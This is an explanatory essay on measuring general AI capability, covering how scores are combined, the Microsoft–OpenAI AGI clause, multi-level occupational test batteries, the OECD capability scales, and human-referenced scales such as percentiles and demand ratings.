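An average can hide a missing ability when the cut-off is low, but not when it is close to the maximum. If the cut-off is lowered from 100 to 95, a system with full marks on nine abilities and 6 out of 10 on the last would pass with 96. It couldn't pass with the last ability missing altogether, because the other nine add up to only 90. At a cut-off of 80, a system could lack two abilities completely and still pass with full marks on the other eight.

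### What an average can hide

Khoja and Hiscott write that a complete system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". If so, it is hard to see why GPT-5, with no score for storing memories, should count as more than halfway to AGI. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets brilliance at some abilities make up for the complete absence of others. The proposed alternative uses a family of averages:

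M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on n abilities, and p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

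Suppose a specialist system scores 100 on eight abilities and 10 on two, while an all-rounder scores 65 on all ten.

| Way of combining scores | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | 63 | 65 |
| Harmonic mean | 36 | 65 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 65 |

The specialist's eight scores of 100 and two scores of 10 multiply to 10^18, so its geometric mean is the tenth root, 10^1.8, or about 63. With a cut-off of 64, the specialist passes only under the arithmetic mean, while the all-rounder passes under every rule. With a cut-off of 80, only the specialist can pass, and again only under the arithmetic mean.

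The right rule depends on the work. Suppose the scores are percentages of tasks done correctly, and an office has equal numbers of ten separate kinds of task. The specialist will get 82 percent right and the all-rounder 65 percent, so the arithmetic mean is the right rule for this office. The office could do better still by giving the specialist the eight kinds of task it has mastered and leaving the other two to people.

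But suppose every job requires all ten abilities in turn, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If mistakes are independent, the specialist will complete 1 percent of jobs and the all-rounder about 1.3 percent. The geometric mean ranks them correctly for this work, but a score in the sixties does not show that both would be nearly useless.

Fourati argues that general intelligence is more like the second case. Reasoning depends on working memory, for example, and many complex systems are limited by their weakest part. Fourati also cites the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests, but, as Thomson showed with dice, that doesn't mean the abilities depend on one another.

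Severe memory loss is a difficult case for rules based on an average score and for rules based on the lowest score. After brain surgery in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could no longer form new conscious memories, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. A rule based on the lowest score would give him close to zero, and few people would say that he had no general intelligence, so an average describes his mind better. But he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life, and he couldn't have run a month-long project for an employer. His lowest score is a better guide to whether he could do that job.

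Fourati averages the results for every value of p from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one. On this "coherence" measure, GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24. Their ordinary averages in this calculation are 27 and 58, though Hendrycks and colleagues report 57 for GPT-5.

The scores of 7 and 24 depend partly on a technical choice. If any ability scores zero, the geometric and harmonic means are also zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. With a floor of one millionth of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean is 16. A floor of 1 percent would raise it to about 39, and would raise the coherence score from 24 to about 36. No memory test could distinguish between those two floors, yet the choice between them would determine whether GPT-5 passed a cut-off of 30.

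For the same reason, the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to a first small improvement in a missing ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on storing memories but is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises by only 3 points, to 61, while the geometric mean jumps from 16 to about 55. A jump would be reasonable if memory had been blocking everything else, but someone who saw only the new score might think the model had improved at most things.

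Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's score of 24 is closer to those results than its ordinary average of 58 is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage depends on how hard the questions are. If ARC-AGI-2 had included more easy puzzles, GPT-5 might have scored 58 percent, and the same argument would have favoured the ordinary average.

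### Several lines instead of one

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed another solution in "Levels of AGI", which grades performance and generality separately. Deep Blue could therefore rank near the top for performance without being called AGI. The scheme also treats autonomy separately, so a system doesn't have to act on its own initiative to reach a high level.

Using several levels makes each boundary less important, because a system that narrowly misses one still gets credit for the level below, and readers learn more than that it is "not AGI". But each boundary still needs a justification. Systems at the 50th and 89th percentiles of skilled adults are both "Competent", while a system at the 90th is "Expert", even though it performs almost the same as the one at the 89th.

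The word "most" also contains an unstated cut-off. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on six tasks out of ten and the 40th on the other four. It is an Expert if "most tasks" means more than half, but not even Competent if it means at least 80 percent, a difference of two levels for the same scores. The list of tasks matters just as much, and Aguilera Briones notes that the scheme describes what a good set of tests would need but doesn't supply one.

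### When people need a yes or no

Cut-offs are still useful even when nothing changes sharply at them. In England, a driver breaks the law with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. A driver at 81 is hardly more dangerous than one at 79, but a court has to either convict or acquit. A published limit lets drivers know what is illegal and makes it harder for police to treat similar people differently. The limit also works because a laboratory can measure blood alcohol, and neither the driver nor the police can redefine it after the arrest.

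Contracts, laws and safety rules about AI often need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to release a model or whether a payment is due. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If failing to restrict a dangerous system would do fifty times as much harm as restricting a safe one, restrictions would be worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeded about 2 percent. Aguilera Briones accepts that a rule meant to trigger early protection can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public verdict on AGI. A regulator could therefore sensibly apply its AGI rules to a system that a court, looking at the same evidence, would not call AGI.

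When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, their agreement covered OpenAI's technology only up to the arrival of AGI. According to Kahn, reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI would therefore judge whether its own obligations to Microsoft had ended.

In 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that a later agreement, from 2023, defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is more precise than "human-level" because accountants can measure profit. But profit also depends on prices, costs and competition. A company that gave away a brilliant system would never reach the target, while one with a monopoly on a much less capable product might. OpenAI was far from the target. Kahn cites reports that it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and used up $8 billion in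 cash.

The companies changed the arrangement again in October 2025. As Aguilera Briones describes, Microsoft would keep certain exclusive rights until AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which had a stake in the answer, but the experts would still have needed a definition to apply.

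In April 2026, the companies stopped tying those terms to AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology became non-exclusive and now runs until 2032. According to OpenAI (2026), it will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. The companies didn't say why they dropped it, so the change doesn't prove that the clause was unworkable.

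OpenAI and Microsoft still used cut-offs, but they replaced a disputed condition with two dates and a sum of money, which both sides can check without agreeing on what intelligence is. Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" five months later had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

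## How do you build tests that span professional skill levels?

A contract can avoid the term "AGI", but anyone who wants to know how capable AI has become still has to measure it. One way to do that without a single cut-off is to test an AI system on several occupations at several skill levels, from beginner to leading specialist. Building such a battery takes five steps:

1. Choose occupations that need different abilities.
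2. Define the skill levels in each occupation.
3. Find or write a test for every level.
4. Check that people at each level pass the tests below theirs and usually fail those above.
5. Report all the scores as a profile.

In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's conversation test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He also urged researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do any job, instead of a special program for each one.

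Nilsson's measure has no single pass mark for intelligence, but it counts only jobs that AI can do in full. If AI could do 90 percent of the work in every occupation, it would score zero, and mastering the last 10 percent would raise its score to 100. Dividing each occupation into skill levels allows scores in between.

Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and colleagues built on Nilsson's goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). They thought human intelligence was too varied to measure completely, so they proposed a range of scenarios instead of one test. These included learning what a preschool child learns, playing unfamiliar video games and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. They wanted enough variety that developers couldn't pass by bundling a separate program for each task. For the same reason, a tester should give every test in the battery to one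 system with one harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

### Choosing the occupations

Suppose a designer can test only six occupations. The designer would learn more from software developers, accountants, translators, nurses, electricians and primary-school teachers than from accountants, auditors, bookkeepers, payroll clerks, tax advisers and bank clerks. A system that is good with figures and rules would probably do well on the whole second set. The rest of this section uses the first set as its example.

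Data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could help with this choice. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares what occupations require in nine areas, such as language, vision and handling objects, with what AI can do in each. It covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). A test designer could use only the data on occupational requirements and pick the occupations where these differ most.

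Testing a system on six contrasting occupations is a good way to find its weaknesses, but it can't show what share of all jobs the system could do. Estimating that share would require a random sample of far more than six occupations, with more weight given to those that employ more people.

A test battery made up only of occupations that already have good exams would make AI look more capable than it is. People write exams for knowledge that they can put into words, and AI may do best on that kind of knowledge. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs had the smallest gap between requirements and AI's abilities, while jobs that relied on judgement, social interaction or varied physical work had larger gaps.

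Electricians and nurses also work with their hands. A language model without a robot can't wire a house, so the designer must either count the physical tasks as failures or test only planning and diagnosis. Either choice is defensible if the designer reports it clearly with the results. The example tests only planning and diagnosis.

### Defining the levels

The example uses five levels. They look like this in nursing:

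| Level | Who is at this level | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beginner | Someone in the first weeks of training | Recognise that a resting pulse of 150 needs attention |
| 2. Trainee | Someone halfway through training | Work out how many millilitres of a drug contain the prescribed dose |
| 3. Licensed practitioner | Someone newly allowed to work without supervision | Decide which of four patients to see first |
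| 4. Senior practitioner | Someone who supervises others | Notice that a patient is getting worse although each reading is almost normal |
| 5. Leading specialist | Someone to whom others bring their hardest cases | Write a ward's procedure for a condition on which two guidelines conflict |

Many professions describe skill levels with the stages that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart proposed around 1980: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice follows rules with little regard for the situation, while an expert usually sees what to do at once and can't always explain how. Patricia Benner adapted the stages for nursing, where they became influential.

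*On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha et al., 2025) argues that the Dreyfus stages suit people better than AI. The stages assume that a learner gets continuous experience and feedback, and someone has to judge the learner's behaviour over time. Another difficulty is that the stages describe how people reach their decisions. A machine might reach an expert's answer by working through millions of rules, as a novice with unlimited patience might. A test of results would rank that machine as an expert, while a strict reading of the stages would rank it as a novice.

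Neema and colleagues prefer Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. Their version for engineering has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, create and reflect. The lowest level tests whether a system can recall facts such as equations and the properties of standard components. Higher levels test whether it can work backwards from requirements to a design, deal with behaviour that changes over time, and decide for itself which questions matter.

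Bloom's levels are useful to someone writing test items, but they describe kinds of thinking that people do at every stage of a career. An apprentice electrician might design the wiring for a garden shed, and a leading specialist still has to remember the regulations. If a designer used Bloom's levels as skill levels, the "remember" test could include obscure facts that only specialists know, and the "create" test could include easy designs.

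An occupation's own qualifications are usually the best starting point. Thousands of people have taken the exams, the pass marks already exist, and employers know what a licence allows its holder to do. Bloom's taxonomy can help the designer include several kinds of thinking at each level. But licences rarely extend above level 3 or 4, because leading specialists owe their position more to reputation than to exams. For the top levels, the designer may have to ask people in the occupation whom they consult about their hardest cases. The Dreyfus descriptions can help those people explain what sets the specialists apart.

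### Finding tests, and writing the missing ones

Test designers can draw questions from existing professional licensing exams. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) built the KMMLU-Pro benchmark from 2,822 questions in South Korea's licensing exams for 14 professions, including physician, lawyer, patent attorney and customs broker. They took the questions from official documents for the most recent year's exams. They plan to replace the questions every year so that models have less chance to learn the answers during training.

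They also applied the official pass rules. For most of the licences, a candidate needs at least 60 percent overall and at least 40 percent in every subject. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1 percent, and passed 10 exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, scored 77.7 percent but passed 12, failing only the exams for public accountants and judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. Three other models scored above 85 percent on the pharmacists' exam but failed because they scored too low on the law section. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, but they show that applying pass rules can uncover weaknesses that are easy to miss in an average.

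KMMLU-Pro covers many professions, but only at the level of someone about to enter them. Korea's technical qualifications span more levels, from craftsman to professional engineer. KMMLU, an older benchmark, drew about 35,000 questions from Korean exams, starting at high-school level. But Hong and colleagues found errors in 7.7 percent of its test questions, including some that gave away the answer, and about 5 percent overlapped with the questions provided for training.

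Hong and colleagues built KMMLU-Redux, a cleaner version, from 2,587 questions in 100 technical exams that require a degree or at least nine years' experience. Of these, 596 come from exams that require more than nine years, so a designer could separate two levels, but the set leaves out lower levels. They also removed questions that at least four of seven small AI models answered correctly, which cut the set by 38.6 percent. This makes sense if the aim is to separate strong models, but the scores no longer correspond to human exam results. The 60 percent pass mark was meant for exams that include easy questions, so it is a stricter standard without them.

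Certificates for construction managers in the United States come in pairs, one foundational and one advanced. *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two AI models on 689 practice questions from the official study guides for four of these certificates.

| Certificate | Level | Questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified Associate Constructor | Foundational | 100 | 87.0% | 86.0% |
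| Certified Professional Constructor | Advanced | 489 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| Certified Associate Construction Manager | Foundational | 50 | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Certified Construction Manager | Advanced | 50 | 78.0% | 88.0% |

Both models did worse at the advanced level in both pairs, as people presumably would. The type of question may be part of the reason. In the second pair, 26 of the 50 foundational questions needed several steps of reasoning, compared with 46 of the 50 advanced ones. Across all four exams, GPT-4o got 85.7 percent of single-step questions right and 76.5 percent of multi-step ones. At those rates, the larger share of multi-step questions would by itself produce about 4 points of the 10-point drop.

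Level 5 usually has no existing exam, so the designer has to commission one. Leading specialists are expensive, and they disagree about hard cases. Dropping every item they disagree on would leave a test with clear answers but remove many of the judgement calls that distinguish the level. Designers can instead use old cases whose outcome is now known, such as a fault that electricians eventually traced or a diagnosis that surgery confirmed. They can also have specialists grade answers without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Tests built from real work are another option, but they raise other problems.

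### How many items each test needs

A score on a test is only an estimate of how a system would do on all the questions that the designer might have asked. If p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of items, the uncertainty either way, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is about

2 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 100 items and a score near 50 percent, the uncertainty (two standard errors) is 2 × √(0.25 / 100) = 0.10, or 10 points. A system that scores 52 percent could easily have a true success rate of 45 or 60 percent. Halving the uncertainty to 5 points takes four times as many items, or 400. The uncertainty is smaller for scores near 0 or 100 percent. At 90 percent, it is about 6 points with 100 items.

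Comparing two tests takes even more questions, because both scores are uncertain. In the second pair of construction exams, GPT-4o's score fell from 88 to 78 percent, a difference of only five questions, and the uncertainty in that drop is about 15 points either way. In the first pair, the drop is 6 points and the uncertainty nearly 8. Neither pair alone shows that the advanced exam was harder for GPT-4o. Combining them, with more weight on the larger exams, gives a drop of about 7 points with an uncertainty of just under 7, so there probably was a real difference, though it may well be small.

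Six occupations at five levels make 30 tests, so 100 items per test would total 3,000, only slightly more than KMMLU-Pro contains. A designer with a smaller budget could start with 30 items per test and add more only where the score is near a pass mark. There would be little reason to ask 70 more questions of a system that has already passed a test with 29 out of 30.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten questions about the same patient provide less information than ten about different patients, because one misunderstanding can make every answer wrong. Multiple-choice questions also raise the score that indicates no knowledge. Guessing among four options gets about 25 percent right, so 25 percent should count as knowing nothing. The tests in the example use short written answers, which makes a score of 10 possible.

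### Checking the levels on people

Even an experienced designer can misjudge which tests are harder. To check, the designer recruits people from all five levels and has everyone take all five tests. Here are the percentages who passed, using invented results for 40 nurses at each level.

| Nurses | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 90 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
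| Trainees | 100 | 85 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Licensed | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Senior | 100 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 25 |
| Leading specialists | 100 | 70 | 95 | 95 | 85 |

Tests 1, 3 and 5 work as intended, because most people at the right level pass them and most people one level below fail. Test 4 doesn't work, because 80 percent of newly licensed nurses pass it. It may cover things that every nurse learns before getting a licence and leave out some skill that sets senior nurses apart. If an AI system passed this test, the designer couldn't conclude that it had reached the senior level.

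Test 2 has a different fault, since 30 percent of leading specialists fail it. They may have forgotten textbook facts they haven't needed for years. Such facts might belong in a test of student learning, but a test of nursing skill should probably omit them or let everyone look them up.

A pass rate on a single exam can't replace this check. Xiong and colleagues mention that only 34 percent of the 691 candidates for the foundational exam, the Associate Constructor, passed in spring 2024. That rate shows that the exam is hard for those who take it, but not how holders of the advanced certificate would do on it or how foundational candidates would do on the advanced exam.

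Checking all six occupations this way would take 1,200 people, each answering 500 questions. To save time, the designer could give each person only the test for their own level and the ones just above and below it. The choice of people matters more than the number. If "senior" means ten years in the job, the group will include people who stopped improving after two years. The designer should choose people by their qualifications, their responsibilities or their colleagues' judgment.

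### What the grid shows

Suppose two AI systems take the whole battery, and the pass mark on every test is 60%. Each cell gives the percentage of items system A got right, followed by the percentage for system B.

| Occupation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 98 / 95 | 97 / 90 | 95 / 80 | 90 / 52 | 80 / 30 |
| Accountant | 96 / 94 | 38 / 88 | 90 / 78 | 86 / 48 | 80 / 30 |
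| Translator | 97 / 95 | 95 / 91 | 92 / 82 | 85 / 54 | 71 / 31 |
| Nurse | 85 / 93 | 70 / 87 | 64 / 76 | 45 / 48 | 26 / 27 |
| Electrician | 62 / 86 | 44 / 78 | 31 / 66 | 18 / 38 | 10 / 18 |
| Teacher | 76 / 92 | 62 / 86 | 46 / 75 | 31 / 47 | 20 / 25 |

Both systems average exactly 66, so a tester who applied the pass mark to the average would pass both and rate them equal. But A matches leading specialists in software and translation and falls below trainee level as an electrician, while B performs like a newly licensed practitioner in all six occupations.

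A software company would choose A, while a charity that wanted one system to answer basic questions from nurses, electricians and teachers would choose B. B has the higher average at level 3, by 76 to 70, and A has the higher average at level 5, by 48 to 27, so the ranking depends on which level matters to the user.

The grid also helps show what kind of improvement a new version has made. If a new version of B scored 66 at level 4 in every occupation and stayed the same elsewhere, it would have moved from newly licensed to senior work in all of them, but its average would rise by only about 4 points. A new version of A could raise its average by the same amount by improving only as an electrician.

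With 100 items in each test, six scores are too close to 60 to show whether the system would pass a longer test. They are A's 62 as a beginner electrician, 62 as a trainee teacher and 64 as a licensed nurse, and B's level 4 scores of 52 in software and 54 in translation, along with its 66 as a licensed electrician. A report should mark these scores as undecided and warn readers that in a table of 60 results, about three will differ from the true value by more than the stated uncertainty, purely by chance.

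The 30 tests still don't form one common scale, and building one takes further work. Level 4 in translation may be easier or harder to reach than level 4 in nursing. Within one occupation, however, the designer has already checked the order of the levels by testing people.

### When hard for people is not hard for AI

System A's accountancy results look wrong. It scores 80 percent on the test for leading specialists but 38 percent on the test for trainees. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and very few accountants would show the same pattern.

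In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described an ideal scale on which anyone who passes a hard item also passes all the easier ones, so the highest level someone has passed is enough to describe them. Professional exams come fairly close to this for people, who learn the basics first and build on them. AI systems don't have to learn in that order. Tax law is difficult for trainees partly because there is so much to read, which is no great obstacle for a language model. Sorting a box of crumpled receipts is easy for trainees because they have eyes, hands and years of experience with paper, but people write little about how to do it, so a model has little to learn from.

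In the construction exams, for example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 each correctly answered only four of the nine questions with figures, compared with about 84 percent of the text-only questions. Seven of the nine were in the foundational exam for Associate Constructors, and none were in the advanced exam paired with it. A foundational exam with more drawings could have been harder for these models than the advanced one. With only nine questions, the uncertainty is about 33 percentage points, so the size of the weakness is unclear, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

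A designer can find such reversals in three steps:

1. **Look along each row of the grid.** A clear failure at one level followed by a clear pass at a higher one needs an explanation. If several unrelated systems show the same reversal, the cause probably lies in how AI differs from people. If only one does, it may be a quirk of that system.
2. **Find the items responsible.** Exam boards use a method called differential item functioning to check whether questions are unfair to some groups. They compare people from different groups who have the same total score. Suppose that among test-takers with a total of about 70 percent, 95 percent of the people get a question about a receipt right and only 20 percent of the AI systems do. The question is then much harder for AI than overall ability would lead anyone to expect.
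3. **Change one thing and test again.** The designer could type out the receipts and give A the same questions. If its score rose from 38 to 90, the problem was reading the scans. If it stayed at 38, the difficulty would be in the bookkeeping. A harness that failed to open the image files could also cause the low score, and the designer should rule that out first.

The designer could then rearrange the levels to suit AI, but different systems might need different orders, and the levels would no longer show how AI compares with people. It is better to keep the human order and report the reversal. Calling A a "level 5 accountant" would mislead an employer who assumed it could also do a trainee's work. Calling it level 1, because it fails at level 2, would hide most of what it can do.

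### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD took the other approach and ordered its levels by difficulty for AI. Its AI Capability Indicators, published as a trial version in 2025, grade AI from 1 to 5 on each of nine human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 specialists in computing, psychology and assessment developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*.

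The ratings below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, and the example tasks come from the OECD's full description of the scales.

| Ability | Rating | Example of a task at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Hold a conversation that depends on context and wide knowledge |
| Social interaction | 2 | Take turns with others at a road junction |
| Problem solving | 2 | Solve a science problem described in everyday words |
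| Creativity | 3 | Write a funny, personal wedding speech |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Work out how to use an unfamiliar door handle |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Do household tasks in changing surroundings |
| Vision | 3 | See well enough to do varied kitchen tasks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Set a table for a meal |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Both carry supplies and clean in a hospital |

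The ratings describe AI as of November 2024, so they are out of date in such a fast-moving field. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* defers reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1 to the next edition. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

Some of the levels would be in a very different order for people. On the creativity scale, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and found strategies that surprised experts, is at level 3 and the wedding speech is at level 4, even though most people could write a passable wedding speech and nobody can beat AlphaZero at chess. On the knowledge scale, keeping financial accounts is at level 1 and housework is at level 4. A test designer who labelled these levels "trainee" or "specialist" would therefore badly misjudge human skill.

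The OECD acknowledges that every rating is a 2 or a 3 partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what it had not yet achieved at the upper ones, so the state of the art was bound to fall somewhere in the middle.

Each of the nine ratings is for the best AI of any kind on that scale, so together they don't describe any one system. Creativity gets a 3 because of programs such as AlphaZero, although the OECD considers language models typical of level 2. The same rating can also cover very different strengths. GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog Aibo both got a 2 for social interaction, GPT-4o because it remembers conversations well and Aibo because it has a body and a basic identity.

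The OECD's scales cover abilities that professional exams mostly miss, such as reading a group's mood or handling fragile objects. Few good tests of these abilities exist, so the OECD often relies on expert judgement. Its review of robotic manipulation found no benchmark that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. The experts also placed the same weakness at different levels on different scales. AI stops making up facts only at level 5 on the knowledge scale, but it can critically evaluate what it knows at level 3 on the metacognition scale. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, which the OECD lists as a problem to fix.

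The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That would bring back a single, very demanding cut-off. Level 5 for manipulation includes helping someone to get dressed, so an AI without a robot body would fall short even if it outperformed leading specialists at every kind of office work.

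## How can different tests share one human scale?

A score of 80 percent on a law exam doesn't mean the same as 80 percent on a plumbing exam, because one exam may be much harder. The same goes for level 4 in nursing and in translation. To compare results across fields, a tester needs a common unit. Researchers have proposed four: a system's rank among people, the demands of a question, the share of the world's population that could answer it, and the time a skilled person would need.

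### Rank among people

Suppose the same 1,000 adults take a law exam and a plumbing exam. They average 60 percent on law, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The plumbing exam is easier, with an average of 85 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores on each exam follow a bell curve, an AI system that gets 80 percent on both beats about 84 percent of the adults at law but only about 16 percent at plumbing.

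Burnell and colleagues want to do this for ten mental faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Testers would keep the questions private so developers couldn't train on them, and an independent party would audit the questions and results. Each faculty would have several tests in different formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores.

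Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median on even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample on any test in the battery. They considered requiring the top score in the sample instead, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000, ten people score above the 99th percentile, while the maximum depends on one person, whose score may be partly due to luck.

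Much of the battery didn't exist when Burnell and colleagues published the framework in March 2026. They announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Percentiles are easy to understand, but they make poor units for measuring progress. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation takes a system from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but from the 99th only to about 99.5. A system that improved at a constant rate would therefore seem to pass ordinary people quickly and then slow down as it reached the best.

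### One bar exam, several percentiles

A percentile also depends on the norm group, and GPT-4's bar exam result is an example. When OpenAI released the model in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers, and put this at around the top 10 percent of test-takers.

Eric Martínez checked that claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024). The figure seemed to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, so they were weaker than the usual candidates. He also estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

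| Norm group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | Not estimated |
| July test-takers | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Every row uses the same GPT-4 answers. For a law firm that wants to compare GPT-4 with newly qualified lawyers, people who passed are the right comparison group. Against them, GPT-4 was about average overall and weak on the essays, the part most like a lawyer's work. Martínez also doubted the essay marks because the grading differed from the official procedure.

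Among the adults that Burnell and colleagues propose as a norm group, GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 would instead have put it near the 99th percentile, probably, because only about one American adult in 200 is a lawyer. That percentile would be correct, but it would mostly reflect how few people study law. Reports on professional tests should give at least two percentiles, one among adults in general and one among people who do the job.

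### What a question demands

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare testing to the high jump. We learn little from the fact that an athlete cleared 85 percent of her attempts unless we know how high the bar was. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a battery of 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated for difficulty on the same 18 scales. A rubric for each scale describes what an item at each level requires, from 0 (the item doesn't need this ability at all) to 5 or above. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task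 is.

In one classic puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for the marble. The puzzle might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

The method turns a system's answers into an ability in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the rubrics to rate every item on all 18 scales.
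2. The system under test answers the items.
3. For each scale, the tester keeps only the items on which no other demand is higher, so that failures are likely to come from the ability in question.
4. The tester plots the success rate at each level and fits a curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50 percent.

The curve has the same form as the one Epoch AI uses for its index:

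chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − d)))

Here θ is the system's ability, d is the item's demand level, and a determines how steeply success falls as demand rises. Suppose a system gets 88 percent of level 3 items right and 27 percent of level 5 items. Its odds of success are about 7.3 to 1 at level 3 and 0.37 to 1 at level 5, and the natural logarithms of these odds are about 2 and −1. The logarithm falls by 3 over two levels, or 1.5 per level. It reaches zero, where the odds are even, at level 3 + 2/1.5, so the system's ability is about 4.3.

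In ordinary item response theory, the source of Epoch AI's formula, a computer estimates every question's difficulty and every test-taker's ability together from a table of right and wrong answers. Nobody rates the questions in advance. A question counts as hard if even able test-takers often get it wrong, so its estimated difficulty depends on who took the test. Sorting crumpled receipts might be easier than a tax law question for accountants but harder for language models.

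Because the rubrics already supply d, Zhou and colleagues can estimate a system's ability from its own answers alone, and adding a stronger model doesn't change the other systems' results. The estimate also depends less on which items are in the test. The language model Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and got 62 percent of the relevant items right. Zhou and colleagues point out that filling the test with copies of the test's level 5 items would push the model's average score below 40 percent but leave its ability at 4.3.

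The ratings also help predict results on new tests. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the item demands 4. Zhou and colleagues trained predictors for each of 15 language models on the demand ratings. On unfamiliar benchmarks, these predictors did better than ones that used the wording of the questions. This is some of the best evidence that the scales measure something real, because arbitrary ratings wouldn't carry over to new tests.

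One worry is that a language model rates the questions that other language models then answer. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with levels that five people had agreed on. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Prunty and colleagues, who use the same method for workplace tasks, add that people write the rubrics and the rating model only applies them. A rating model could still misjudge questions of a kind unfamiliar to language models, such as those about physical space.

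The larger problem is that the 18 scales don't yet form a single human scale. Level 4 in logic and level 4 in understanding other minds are both labelled "high", but the rubrics alone can't show that they are equally high for people.

### How rare an ability is

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), connects the levels to people. An item's level depends on p, the share of the world's population that would get it right:

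L = −log_B(p)

With a base B of 10, an item's level is the number of times you divide the population by ten to get the share that can solve it. An item that everyone can solve is at level 0, one that 10 percent can solve is at level 1, and one that 1 percent can solve is at level 2. The level depends only on this share, whether the question is about contracts or boilers, so the law exam and the plumbing exam could share one scale.

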